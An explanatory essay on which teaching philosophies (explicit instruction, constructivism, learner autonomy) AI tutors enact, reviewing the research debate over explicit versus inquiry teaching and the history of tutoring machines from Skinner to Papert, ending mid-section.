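# Which teaching philosophies AI tutors enact, and who chose them

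## What would a teaching philosophy look like in a tutor's behaviour?

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a person learn through conversation, usually in writing. The learner types a question or an attempt at a problem, and the program replies with an explanation, hint, question or answer. Designers of intelligent tutoring systems, the AI tutors that came before today's chatbots, had to write every teaching rule and piece of feedback by hand. The research survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single prompt is now enough to produce a fluent tutor, and that products such as Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy, already reach millions of students.

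The change came with the large language model, a program that developers train to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example answers and on judgements, made by people or other models, about which of several answers is better. This further training, called instruction tuning, gives a chatbot most of its habits, including how it responds to someone who is stuck. A company or school can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. A short example is "You are a patient maths tutor, and you never give the final answer."

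A system prompt can change a tutor's teaching style without changing the underlying model. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) randomly assigned students to three versions of one tutor's prompt. The "constructivist" version had students put the problem in their own words and explain their reasoning. The "behaviourist" version emphasised structured, repetitive practice with immediate feedback, and the "social learning" version cast the tutor as a learning buddy. Those labels come from a dispute among teachers, much older than the software, about whether to explain first or let pupils try, and how much say pupils should have.

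### Three philosophies in their holders' terms

In explicit instruction, the teacher explains and demonstrates a skill, then guides pupils as they practise it. The educational researcher Barak Rosenshine defined it in 1987 as "a systematic method of teaching with emphasis on proceeding in small steps", with checks on understanding and active, successful participation by every pupil. Archer and Hughes (2011) quote that definition in *Explicit Instruction* and describe how a teacher applies it. The teacher states the purpose of the lesson, checks that pupils have the skills they need for it, and demonstrates the new skill while thinking aloud. Then the pupils practise, with a lot of help at first and less as they succeed.

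The reasoning behind this is partly about errors. A pupil who gets most of the practice wrong is practising mistakes, so Archer and Hughes pass on a recommendation that pupils should answer about 80 per cent of questions correctly during initial instruction and 90 to 95 per cent when they work alone. It is also about time. Children can learn to form letters by gluing dried lima beans to paper, and may enjoy it, but Archer and Hughes think that showing them how to write the letters is quicker and works better. (Direct Instruction, with capitals, is Siegfried Engelmann's scripted programme. It uses most of the same procedures and puts more weight on the design of the curriculum.)

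Constructivism began as a theory of knowledge, and its advocates trace it back to the psychologist Jean Piaget and well before him. Von Glasersfeld (1989), one of the main ones, gave it two principles in *Constructivism in Education*. The first is that "knowledge is not passively received but actively built up by the cognizing subject". The second is that thinking serves to organise a person's experience, not to uncover a reality independent of it. He called accepting only the first principle "trivial" constructivism.

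He concluded that teachers cannot transfer knowledge to a pupil through words, but can use words to guide the pupil's own construction of it. He separated teaching, which aims at understanding, from training, which aims only at getting a behaviour repeated. He also wanted teachers to take an interest in errors, because they show how a pupil is making sense of the problem.

None of this settles how to run a lesson. A supporter of explicit instruction could accept the first principle and reply that learners build knowledge best from a clear demonstration. As a teaching method, constructivism is more specific. It has learners do more of the reasoning before anyone tells them the answer. An article from the American teachers' union AFT, written by advocates of guided instruction, describes a mathematics lesson of this type. Pupils work on a problem in small groups, with or without hints, and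 the class discusses the groups' solutions. The teacher may wait quite some time before indicating which one is correct. In some of these classrooms, the teacher then explains the solution to anyone who has not found it. Although this description comes from opponents of the method, it is concrete enough to compare with what a tutor does.

Learner autonomy is the learner's control over goals, pace, method and the amount of help. Its founding text is Henri Holec's 1979 study of adult language learning for the Council of Europe. Little's *University language centres, self-access learning and learner autonomy* reports that Holec described the autonomous learner as "capable of taking charge of his own learning". Taking charge meant setting objectives, defining the content and its progression, choosing methods, monitoring the process and evaluating the result.

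Holec thought of autonomy as an ability that people mostly have to learn deliberately. Little, who ran a university language centre, saw that when universities opened self-study facilities, the students who came were usually poorly equipped to direct themselves. His model of autonomy was a Danish middle school where pupils set goals, chose activities and judged the results, but within the official curriculum, in groups and with a teacher present. Writing about schoolchildren, the psychologist Carl Rogers argued that a teacher who trusts the learner can let him choose "his own way and his own direction" (quoted in Kappan's *Freedom to Learn*).

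Explicit instruction and constructivism differ on how to teach. Learner autonomy concerns who decides, and an autonomous learner may choose to have everything explained. Mastery learning is narrower than these three philosophies. It is the rule that a learner moves on only after showing command of the present step. Either an explicit or a constructivist teacher can adopt it, but it fits less easily with autonomy because a pupil under a strict mastery rule cannot skip ahead. Researchers still dispute which of these philosophies serves pupils best.

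### Five choices an observer can check

Someone who had only the transcripts of a tutor's conversations, and no access to its system prompt or its makers, could still look for five things:

1. Who sets the goal. The thing to watch is what happens when the pupil wants something else, such as a quick answer before a deadline.
2. Who sets the order. Either the tutor or the pupil picks the next step and the next problem, and there may or may not be a test to pass before moving on.
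3. Whether explanation or attempt comes first.
4. When the full solution appears: at once, after some number of tries, on request or never.
5. What counts as success. This shows in the point at which the tutor stops, or congratulates the pupil.

These choices cover most of Holec's list. The third and fourth split his "methods" in two because that is where explicit instruction and constructivism differ.

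People can judge consistently at least how much help a tutor gives. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) sorted chatbot replies into five levels, from least to most help: no real help, prompting (the tutor tells the pupil to think or try), hinting (the tutor names a relevant idea or says where an error is), explaining (the tutor sets out an approach that the pupil must still apply) and solving (the tutor gives a complete solution). Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 replies and agreed on 95 per cent of them.

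The scale measures how much help one reply gives, which mostly bears on the fourth choice. An explanation that leads into practice and one that doesn't would get the same label. To tell them apart, an observer also needs to look at the other four choices, often over several turns of the conversation.

### One equation, four replies

Suppose a pupil tells a tutor that they are stuck on 3x + 5 = 20.

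One tutor gives the complete answer: "x = 5. Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide both sides by 3."

A tutor in the explicit style starts with a worked example, a similar problem shown with its full solution: "Let's do one like it first. In 2x + 3 = 11, we start with x, double it, and add 3 to get 11. To find x, we undo the last step first. Taking 3 from both sides leaves 2x = 8, and halving both sides gives x = 4. We can check that 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. In your problem, 3x + 5 = 20, what will you take from both sides? After that I have two more for you, and I'll help less each time."

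A third tutor relies on questions that lead the learner towards an answer, such as "What is happening to x on the left-hand side? Which part could you undo first, and what would you then have to do to the other side?" AI companies often call this Socratic questioning.

The last tutor lets the learner choose what kind of help to get: "I can show you the whole solution, work through a similar equation, give you one hint, or look at what you've tried. Which would you like? And do you just need this answer, or are you preparing for a test?"

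| | Complete answer | Explicit instruction | Guiding questions | Learner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The tutor, by assuming that the pupil wants this answer | The tutor: to solve equations of this type | The tutor: to reach this answer by reasoning | The pupil |
| Who sets the order | Nobody: there is only one step | The tutor: example, helped practice, practice alone | The tutor, through the order of its questions | The pupil |
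| Explanation or attempt first | Explanation | Explanation, on a similar problem | Attempt | Whichever the pupil picks |
| When the full solution appears | At once | At once for the example; for the pupil's own problem, after an attempt | When the pupil works it out, if at all | When the pupil asks |
| What counts as success | The pupil has the answer | The pupil solves new equations without help | The pupil finds x = 5 | Whatever the pupil set out to do |

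Some of these entries are more certain than others. The pupil said only that they were stuck, which might mean that homework is due in five minutes or that they have not understood algebra for a month. The first tutor guesses the pupil's goal without asking, though it can look like the most obliging of the four because it puts no conditions on its help. Only the last tutor leaves the goal open.

The table's entries on success are partly predictions of what the tutors will do next. If the second tutor stops as soon as the pupil writes x = 5, it has broken its promise of two more problems, and its standard of success is the same as the first tutor's. If it sets 4x + 7 = 31 and waits while the pupil works alone, the entry is right. A mastery rule would also show in the problems a tutor sets. Before returning to 3x + 5 = 20, a mastery tutor might set x + 5 = 20 and 3x = 15, and would keep setting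 equations like those until the pupil could solve them reliably.

### Telling is not explicit instruction, and asking is not constructivism

The first reply is clear, direct and correct, and shows its steps, so it can easily be mistaken for explicit instruction, but it leaves out most of the method. The pupil practises nothing, and the tutor has no way of finding out whether the pupil understood. The tutor also can't withdraw its help gradually, because it has given all of it at once. Pupils practise after each small step in the ten principles that Rosenshine published in 2012, which the Chartered College of Teaching's *Applying Rosenshine to primary practice* sets out for teachers. Archer and Hughes say that a lesson need not include every element of explicit instruction, but they predict disaster for a teacher who introduces a complex strategy without checking prerequisites, demonstrating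 clearly and supporting the first attempts.

Practice and checking matter because an explanation can make students feel they understand something when they don't. In a blog post, *Can LLMs be personal tutors?*, the assessment company No More Marking retells a puzzle from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science. Students would read a chapter of a physics textbook, say they had understood it, and then get the questions at the end wrong. Kuhn concluded that they needed many more examples and questions. No More Marking applies this to chatbots, which are good at explaining, and argues that pupils need software that asks them questions.

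Withdrawing help is harder for a chatbot than asking questions, because it depends on knowing how well the pupil is doing. Beale (2025), in *Dialogic Pedagogy for Large Language Models*, observed that a language model's only information about a student is what the student types, and that the models of the time did not reduce their help as a learner improved unless someone structured the interaction to make them.

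Whether instruction is explicit depends on the whole course of teaching, so a chatbot's complete answer can still be part of explicit instruction when the rest happens elsewhere. For example, a pupil whose teacher demonstrated the method in the morning and will check the exercises the next day may need only one clear solution in the evening.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a tutor is constructivist because it asks a series of questions. A tutor might ask "What is 20 minus 5?" and then "What is 15 divided by 3?" The pupil does two calculations and arrives at x = 5, but the tutor did all the algebra by deciding to subtract first and then divide. The guiding questions in the third reply above are more open, but they also steer the pupil towards one method, undoing the steps in reverse order.

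Questions are a poor marker of a tutor's teaching philosophy, since explicit instruction is full of them. Archer and Hughes list frequent responses from pupils among its elements, so a teacher following their advice would ask a question every few moments to check whether the class was keeping up. The psychologist Jerome Bruner wrote in *The Culture of Education* that most questions teachers ask in ordinary classrooms are about particulars that a pupil can answer in a few words, or with yes or no.

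A better test is how the tutor responds when the pupil does something unexpected. Suppose a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 adds 3x and 5 to get 8x, and concludes that x = 2.5. A tutor following a fixed sequence of steps will say that this is not quite right and ask again what to subtract from both sides. A constructivist of von Glasersfeld's type would want to know what the pupil thinks 3x means, and might ask them to put 2.5 back into the left-hand side. The pupil would get 12.5 instead of 20 and have to work out why. Both tutors ask a question and withhold the answer, but only the second lets the pupil's thinking change what happens next.

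### Philosophies that nobody stated

A tutor can enact a teaching philosophy that nobody has stated. Bruner argued that anyone helping a child, whether a mother, teacher or babysitter, acts on notions of what children's minds are like and how they learn, and may be unable to put those notions into words. He called this folk pedagogy. For example, someone who demonstrates a skill assumes that the child can learn it by being shown, while someone who recites facts treats the child's mind as a receptacle. Bruner thought that every choice of teaching practice implies some conception of the learner, and that the learner may in time adopt it.

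An AI tutor's replies can reflect a teaching philosophy whether or not the model has any ideas about teaching. It can consistently reply as if the pupil needs an answer, or as if the pupil needs practice. This behaviour may differ from what the company advertises. For example, transcripts could show that a tutor sold as Socratic gives the answer the second time a pupil asks for it.

A pattern can also appear when nobody has given the chatbot any teaching instructions. Lee and colleagues applied their five-level scale to 14,637 replies that 203 students received in an introductory AI course at an American university in 2024 and 2025. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its entire system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Even so, 55.2 per cent of the replies gave a complete solution, 40.3 per cent explained an approach, and 0.3 per cent gave a hint.

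Lee and colleagues used a model to do most of the sorting. When they compared its labels with their own, they found that it had mislabelled full solutions as explanations far more often than the reverse, so the true share of complete solutions was probably higher than 55 per cent. This was one course and one model, and many of the students had asked for code and got it. But the replies were consistent enough to amount to a position on when to give the solution, which the system prompt did not mention.

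## What does the evidence say about explicit instruction and discovery?

Researchers have spent more than half a century comparing lessons that explain first with lessons that let pupils work things out, and they still disagree about the results. Many use "direct instruction", in lower case, to mean explicit instruction in general. The alternatives include discovery learning, in which pupils get little or no help, and inquiry learning, in which they investigate a question and draw conclusions from evidence, usually with a teacher guiding them. Much of the argument has been about whether discovery and inquiry learning are really different.

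### Project Follow Through

The largest early comparison began in 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson directed the US Office of Education to improve the early schooling of poor children. The resulting programme, Project Follow Through, was also an experiment. Athabasca University's course page on the project, *Direct Instruction Evidence*, describes its method as planned variation, in which the sponsor of each teaching model followed its own theory and ran its own curriculum. The evaluation covered 13 models, including Engelmann's Direct Instruction, and more than 20,000 children over four years.

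Abt Associates, the research company that analysed the data, reported in 1977 that models emphasising basic skills did better than the rest. Direct Instruction was one of the basic-skills models, and its supporters still cite the finding.

A panel funded by the Ford Foundation reviewed the report, reanalysed some of the data and rejected that conclusion. *No Simple Answer* (House, Glass and colleagues, 1978) reports the panel's objections, beginning with the labels. Nearly all the models taught reading, writing and arithmetic, and the ones Abt had labelled "cognitive" put just as much weight on reading with comprehension. The achievement test favoured models that drilled spelling, punctuation and similar mechanics. Nobody tested whether a child could read aloud, write a story or turn an everyday problem into numbers. The statistics were also fragile, since the number of pupils in a model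 affected how good it looked. When the panel tried other methods it considered equally defensible, the reliable differences between types of model disappeared. The panel wrote that the truth "may well lie between, but no one can know exactly where."

It did accept Abt's finding that a model could work well in one town and badly in another. The US government's audit office had already warned that design problems would limit any conclusion about which approaches worked (GAO, 1975). The evaluation was a poor way to rank 13 models with different aims, but this does not mean that Direct Instruction failed.

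The evidence for Direct Instruction now extends well beyond Follow Through. In *The Effectiveness of Direct Instruction Curricula* (2018), Stockard, Wood and colleagues combined 328 studies from 1966 to 2016 and found average gains of around half a standard deviation in reading, mathematics and language, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class to roughly the top third. In *Let's talk evidence* (2023), De Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, who favour inquiry teaching, point out that the reviewers did not classify the teaching that the comparison groups received, which might have been the school's usual curriculum or another experimental one. So the review is good evidence that the scripted programme works better than what schools would otherwise have done, but provides little evidence about whether it works better than well-designed inquiry.

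### The working-memory argument

The modern form of the dispute dates from 2006, when the psychologists Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* that supporters of minimal guidance misunderstood how the human mind works. They grouped discovery, problem-based, experiential and inquiry teaching together as approaches in which learners "must discover or construct essential information for themselves".

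Their argument starts with long-term memory. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and reproduce it far better than novices can, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their advantage comes from a huge store of familiar positions. Kirschner and his co-authors thought skill in general depends on this kind of memory, and defined learning as a change in long-term memory.

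New information has to pass through working memory, where conscious thinking happens. Working memory holds about seven items by the classic estimate and perhaps four by a later one, and people may manage only two or three when they have to do something with the items besides remember them. Within 30 seconds, they forget almost anything they don't rehearse. But these limits apply only to unfamiliar material. People can bring any amount of well-learned knowledge back from long-term memory, so someone who knows algebra sees 3x + 5 = 20 as one pattern, while a beginner has to keep track of a multiplication, an addition, an equals sign and an unknown.

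A beginner solving the equation without help must hold it in mind, remember what they are looking for, think of possible moves and recall which ones they have tried. This search for the answer uses working memory, leaving little for noticing why subtracting 5 was a good move and when it would be again. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that people can solve problems for long periods and learn almost nothing, and that teachers should show novices what to do and how to do it. This account of how teaching can overload working memory is called cognitive load theory, and Sweller is its main developer.

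Kirschner and colleagues denied that people construct knowledge better from partial information than from full information. Their argument does not challenge von Glasersfeld's first principle.

The weak point in an argument like this is the step from "searching takes effort" to "searching teaches little", since effort might be good for people. The best evidence for that step is the worked-example effect. In experiments from 1985 onwards, Sweller and Graham Cooper had some algebra students solve problems and others study worked examples of the same kind. Those who studied the examples did better on later test problems. Other researchers have repeated the result many times with different learners and subjects. A badly arranged example can spoil the effect. For instance, if readers have to look back and forth between a diagram and a separate explanation, their effort goes into matching the two.

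The advantage of worked examples also depends on what the learner already knows. It shrinks as learners become more expert and eventually turns into a disadvantage, which Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues named the expertise reversal effect. A pupil who has solved fifty equations gains nothing from reading every step of the fifty-first, and has to process an explanation they didn't need. This is why no fixed amount of help can be right for everybody, and why teachers in the explicit tradition withdraw help as pupils improve.

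Learners may be bad at judging how much guidance they need. Clark found in 1982 that when students could choose between a more and a less guided version of a course, weaker students who chose less guidance tended to enjoy it but learn less. Stronger students who chose the highly structured version, which Clark suggested they expected to take less effort, also liked it but did worse than they would have with more freedom. In a later review of about 70 studies, Clark described experiments in which weaker students scored lower after unguided teaching than before it.

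### An experiment with ramps

Kirschner and colleagues gave particular weight to an experiment by David Klahr and Milena Nigam, *The equivalence of learning paths in early science instruction* (2004). It tested how 112 American third and fourth graders, aged roughly eight to ten, learned to control variables, which means changing only one thing at a time so that any difference in the result must come from that change. The children set up ramps to find out what affects how far a ball rolls. An experimenter showed one group good and bad experiments and explained what made each one good or bad. The other children went on designing their own experiments without examples or feedback.

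In Klahr and Nigam's study, 77 per cent of the children who were given an explanation mastered the method, compared with 23 per cent of those left to discover it. To test whether the discoverers had learned something deeper, the researchers asked all the children about a week later to criticise other pupils' science-fair posters. Children who had mastered the method did about equally well, whichever way they had learned it.

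This is a large difference on a clear outcome, and the poster test is evidence against a common defence of discovery, that people understand more deeply what they find out for themselves. But the discovery group got less help than almost any teacher would give. In *Direct Instruction rocks*, a 2013 reply to Klahr published by the American Physical Society, a critic accepted his conclusion only if "discovery learning" means what Klahr and Nigam meant by it. The taught children were active too, designing their own experiments as well as hearing about good ones.

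Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, studied the same skill in children of the same age over a longer period. De Jong and colleagues cite their work for the conclusion that explicit teaching without sustained practice is not enough to make the skill last. This weakens the case for explicit instruction less than it might seem to, because Archer and Hughes, like Rosenshine, would expect practice to follow a lesson. It does count against using one short demonstration as the model of explicit teaching, a mistake that people on both sides have made.

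### Is inquiry teaching minimally guided?

The main reply to the 2006 article was that it had wrongly treated inquiry and problem-based learning as unguided. Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) made this argument in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, though they agreed that there was little evidence for unguided teaching.

In the problem-based medical courses that Hmelo-Silver and colleagues describe, students keep a whiteboard with columns for the facts of the case, their current hypotheses, what they still need to learn and what they will do next, while a tutor presses them to explain their reasoning. Model-It, another of their examples, is a program for building models of things like a polluted stream. It makes students plan before they build a model and put some of the important parts in place before they test it. Teachers may also stop to give a short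 lecture when students need one. All of this is scaffolding, temporary help that lets learners do what they could not yet do alone, and some of it closely resembles the worked examples and structured worksheets that Kirschner and colleagues recommended. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues concluded that experiments on minimal guidance are "simply irrelevant" to most such teaching.

In *Is Direct Instruction an Answer to the Right Question?*, Kuhn (2007) objected instead that three psychologists had recommended a teaching method for all students without saying what they should learn. She agreed that good teaching always has structure and that worked examples and explanation both have their place. But she wrote that the most pressing question for schools is "not how to teach students but what to teach them". She wanted students to learn inquiry and argument, and she pointed out that the case against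 inquiry teaching implies they would have to learn how to investigate without doing any investigations.

Kuhn's criticism is a little unfair, because Klahr and Nigam taught children an investigative skill by explaining it, and it worked, at least in the short term. But Kuhn's broader point still holds, and medical education shows why. Kirschner and colleagues cited a review in which students on problem-based courses did worse in basic science exams but better in clinical assessments, and ordered more unnecessary tests. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues replied with two other reviews. One also found slightly worse basic science and better clinical knowledge. The other found no difference in factual knowledge and a moderate advantage in applying it. The two sides' findings on exams and clinical work are much the same, and whether they favour problem-based courses depends on what a medical school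 most wants from its graduates.

Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) welcomed their critics' agreement that guidance matters and asked for experiments that change one variable at a time. Inquiry programmes tend to change several at once, so a good result could come from the materials, extra teacher training or something else.

A later meta-analysis, *Does discovery-based instruction enhance learning?* (2011) by Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, combined the results of 164 studies. It analysed assisted and unassisted discovery separately, and showed that how well students learn through discovery depends heavily on the help they get.

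| | Comparisons | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted discovery against explicit instruction | 580 | Explicit instruction ahead by 0.38 standard deviations |
| Assisted discovery against other forms of instruction | 360 | Assisted discovery ahead by 0.30 standard deviations |

Either gap is equivalent to about four places for a pupil in the middle of a class of 30. The result for unassisted discovery supports Kirschner and colleagues on the method they described. The result for assisted discovery is encouraging for inquiry, but it doesn't compare inquiry with explicit teaching alone, because "other forms of instruction" is a mixed category. The assistance could also include feedback and worked examples, which supporters of explicit instruction would consider part of their own approach.

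### Trying the problem before the lesson

Even when pupils need an explanation, it might be better for them to try the problem first. In a 1998 experiment that Hmelo-Silver and colleagues describe, Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford gave some students data from real memory experiments and asked them to explain the pattern. These students then learned much more from a lecture on memory than students who heard the same lecture without having tried to explain the data.

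The psychologist Manu Kapur developed this idea into productive failure, a design in which learners attempt a problem they cannot yet solve and are then taught the solution explicitly. Failing first is supposed to make learners recall whatever relevant knowledge they have and show them what is missing, so that they know what to listen for. The teacher still explains everything in the end, so this is a dispute about order, separate from the one about whether to explain at all.

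Sinha and Kapur's *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) is a meta-analysis of 53 studies and 166 comparisons. Learners who tried problems before instruction scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who had instruction first. In studies that followed the productive failure design closely, the advantage ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. But the results favoured instruction first for children in second to fifth grade and for general skills not tied to one subject. Klahr and Nigam's experiment taught a general skill to young children, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

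Supporters of explicit instruction have experiments with the opposite result. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller found in 2020 that explanation should come first when the material is complex. They attribute this to element interactivity, cognitive load theorists' term for the number of things a learner has to consider at once. Learning chemical symbols involves little interactivity, because a pupil can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about Fe. Rearranging an equation involves a lot, at least for a beginner, because changing one part affects the others.

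On this account, an early attempt does little harm when the material is simple or learners know enough to find it simple. Otherwise, it uses up the working memory they need. This is a plausible way to reconcile the experiments, but it is hard to test because complexity depends partly on the learner. Unless researchers measure complexity before they see the results, they can explain almost any outcome by deciding afterwards that the material was simple or complex.

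### The exchange since 2022

In 2022, Kirschner, Sweller and two co-authors argued that standards for science teaching in the United States and elsewhere recommended inquiry while ignoring most of the evidence against it. According to The Hechinger Report's *Two groups of scholars revive the debate over inquiry vs. direct instruction*, they complained that much of the evidence for inquiry came from classroom studies that had no control group and often mixed inquiry with other changes. They thought controlled experiments and large international surveys both pointed towards explicit teaching.

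De Jong and 12 colleagues replied in 2023, drawing on reviews of the controlled research. One review covered 138 studies, of which 51 per cent found a positive effect of inquiry on conceptual knowledge and 2 per cent found a negative one. Of the 42 studies that made a controlled comparison between more and less inquiry, more than half favoured more and one favoured less. These counts ignore the size of the effects, so a meta-analysis of lessons on controlling variables, the skill that Klahr and Nigam taught, is more useful. It found that learners gained 0.58 standard deviations when teachers stated the rule explicitly and 0.65 when they did not, a difference too small to be meaningful.

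The survey evidence is also mixed. In the 2015 round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, students who reported more inquiry in their science lessons scored lower overall. But in several analyses, scores rose with the amount of inquiry up to a certain level, then fell. In another study, which looked at the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring regions, guided inquiry was associated with higher scores in all 16 regions where schools used it. All of these findings rely on students' recollections of their lessons, and the correlations can't show whether inquiry affects scores or the reverse. Schools might, for instance, give more hands-on work to pupils who are already struggling.

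Some of the most informative studies in the exchange found no advantage for either explicit instruction or inquiry. David Schuster and colleagues designed both kinds of lessons on two physics topics, with equal care, and compared them in a randomised trial during summer courses over five years, with more than 100 participants a year. They found no significant difference. In another project, teachers in the United States and Sweden learned to teach by explicit instruction, by inquiry and by a mixture, and used each method with different classes. The students' knowledge was the same with all three methods.

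Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in their *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper*, disputed how the meta-analyses were used, not their results. Several of the meta-analyses combined strict experiments with evaluations of whole programmes, where new technology, better-organised content or a research team's attention might have caused the gains. They also complained that their opponents had no theory. People have evolved to learn from one another, they argued, and taking in an explanation is far quicker than generating and testing ideas, so it makes little sense to deny students the explanations everyone else relies on.

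The objection about mixed causes is valid for many programme evaluations but has less force against Schuster's trial. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments they trust most tend to be short and can be difficult to run in normal classrooms. An hour-long experiment comparing reading solutions with solving problems doesn't reveal much about a three-week guided investigation. De Jong and colleagues overstated their evidence when they wrote that the literature "persuasively shows" an advantage for inquiry in conceptual knowledge, because some of the best-matched comparisons they cite found none.

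The debate has continued less heatedly. De Jong, Lazonder and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond inquiry or direct instruction*, replied that inquiry does rest on cognitive and social theories of learning, and that adequate teaching always uses several strategies. De Jong, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Why not have the best of both worlds?*, applied principles from explicit instruction within guided inquiry lessons. Teachers already seem to combine the two approaches. Sturrock, Woods-McConney and Maor (2025), in *Science inquiry instruction and direct instruction*, studied how they do so in everyday science lessons.

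Some governments have moved towards explicit instruction. Blackmore (2026), in *A closed circuit of influence*, criticises Australian authorities for making it compulsory in literacy and numeracy, and for relying on a narrow idea of what counts as evidence. The complaint in 2022 was the opposite, that official documents ignored explicit instruction.

### What both sides accept, and where they still part

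Everyone in this exchange now expects teachers to explain some things and to give less help as pupils learn more. Nobody defends leaving novices to discover things unaided, or wants pupils just to sit and listen to explanations. Sweller and colleagues count the independent problem-solving that follows an explanation as part of explicit instruction. They say they don't mind if others call this a mixture of explicit teaching and inquiry, as long as it is clear when each part happens and why.

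They differ mainly on when to explain. Sweller and colleagues think novices facing something complex should always get the explanation first. De Jong and colleagues would allow it before, during or after an investigation. They would use explicit teaching for facts and straightforward procedures, and inquiry for ideas that pupils commonly misunderstand, such as why water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. Productive failure is the finding hardest to reconcile with a strict rule of explaining first, while the results for younger children are the main difficulty for making struggle the rule.

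Both sides agree that prior knowledge matters, but they disagree about what students who lack it need. Sweller and colleagues think they need a full explanation. De Jong and colleagues accept that some familiarity with a topic is necessary, and say that explicit teaching can fill gaps. But they also cite a study of university mathematics in which low achievers who had taken an inquiry-based course earned better grades in later courses than low achievers who had been taught through lectures. The method made no difference for average and high achievers. Guidance during the investigation might explain the low achievers' better grades, since students who know less tend to benefit more from it. The amount of help may also matter more than its type. In a meta-analysis of 72 studies, guidance improved learning from inquiry by about half a standard deviation, and all six kinds, from loose constraints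 to full explanations, worked about equally well.

The disagreement about outcomes will be the hardest to settle with more experiments. A lesson's results depend partly on when pupils are tested. De Jong and colleagues mention classroom research in which explicit teaching led to fewer errors during learning but worse results on a delayed test, which is a problem for the advice that beginners should get 80 per cent of their answers right. Results also depend on whether pupils have to repeat a procedure, explain an idea or use it somewhere unfamiliar. Most tests don't measure some of the benefits that supporters claim for inquiry, such as greater interest in science and confidence in doing it. Sweller and colleagues doubt that inquiry is necessarily more motivating or leads to deeper understanding, and want its supporters to explain how it would. Kuhn would reply that a pupil who sees no point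 in learning something won't learn it for long, however clearly a teacher explains it.

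## Whose theories of learning did earlier tutoring machines follow?

Anyone who builds a teaching machine has to decide how it will respond when a learner gets something wrong. From the 1950s to the 2000s, most builders were psychologists and computer scientists who published their theories of learning under their own names. Some built their machines mainly to test their theories.

### Small steps and few mistakes

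The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner treated learning as a change in behaviour and thought that reinforcement, a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely, produced the change. In *The Engineered Student*, Watters describes how a school lesson persuaded Skinner that something had to be done. The pupils did not find out straight away whether their answers were right, and all had to work at the same pace.

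In *Teaching Machines*, Skinner (1958) argued that a machine should make the pupil write an answer, because choosing from a list exposes them to plausible wrong ones. It should also lead them through a fixed order of steps, each small enough that they can always take it. His programme for spelling "manufacture" had six steps. The pupil copied the word, copied the part it shares with "factory", copied the part it shares with "manual", filled in a missing letter that occurs twice, did the same with another letter, and wrote the whole word in a sentence. Skinner expected even a poor student to complete these steps without a mistake.

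If a younger child made a mistake, the machine cleared the answer and did not move on until the child got it right. The version for older students uncovered the correct answer next to their own, let them mark their own work, and later repeated any item they had got wrong.

Skinner knew that teachers would think his teaching machines made learning too easy. He replied that students who do well with difficult material may have been better students all along, so the difficulty may not explain their success. This is a good objection to anecdotes about struggle, though not to the randomised experiments on productive failure. His own evidence was thin. Nearly 200 Harvard and Radcliffe undergraduates worked through about 1,400 steps in a median of fourteen and a half hours, and most felt they had learned more with less effort, but nobody tested them on the material.

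In the 1960s, the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes put arithmetic practice on computer terminals in schools. He worked from mathematical models of learning, in which each exercise slightly changes the probability of a correct answer. After a first mistake, the program told the pupil to try again. After a second, it printed the answer and had the pupil type it in. After a third, it printed the answer and went on to the next problem. Each day's score set the difficulty of the next day's exercises. Suppes called this drill and practice, and left the explaining to the class teacher.

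### Questions and counterexamples

The computer scientist Jaime Carbonell disliked programs that could only present what an author had written in advance. His SCHOLAR (1970) stored facts about South American geography in a network and composed its own questions from them. Students could interrupt to ask questions, which gave them more control than Skinner's machines did. SCHOLAR handled errors conventionally, marking the answer wrong and supplying the right fact.

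The psychologist Allan Collins wanted a program that could teach reasoning as well as facts. He studied transcripts of human tutors who taught by questioning, and turned their methods into about two dozen if-then rules. Under one rule, if a student gives a reason that isn't sufficient, the tutor finds a case where the reason holds but the result does not. For example, if a student says farmers grow rice in a region because it has plenty of water, the tutor asks why they don't grow it in Oregon, which is wet but too cold. Collins and Albert Stevens used these rules in the design of WHY, a tutor on the causes of rainfall.

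This is more fully Socratic than a string of hints, because the next question depends on what the student believes and the student has to correct that belief. It is also much harder to program. The rules covered only one faulty reason at a time, and Stevens and Collins had to study separately how good tutors decide which of several misunderstandings to address first.

AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis developed from the late 1990s, held longer conversations in ordinary language. Their theory was that people understand something better when they have to explain it. The program asked a question that needed several sentences to answer, such as why an object falls as it does, and compared the student's reply with a list of points a good answer should contain. If a point was missing, AutoTutor gave a hint, then asked for a particular word, and finally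 stated the point itself. If a reply matched a misconception on a second list, the program corrected it immediately. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems like this were expensive to write and had a limited range of conversation.

The conversation itself may not have been what helped. VanLehn et al. (2007) compared physics dialogues, some of them AutoTutor's, with reading a text that covered the same content. When the material suited the students' level, they generally learned as much from reading. Dialogue worked better when beginners studied material written for more advanced students, presumably because they could not have filled the gaps in the text on their own.

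### The child programs the computer

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with Piaget in Geneva, thought all of this put the computer in the wrong role. In *Mindstorms* (1980), he complained that schools were using computers to program children, and proposed that children program the computers instead. He and his colleagues had created the programming language Logo for this purpose. In Logo, a child types commands that move a "turtle", which draws a line as it goes.

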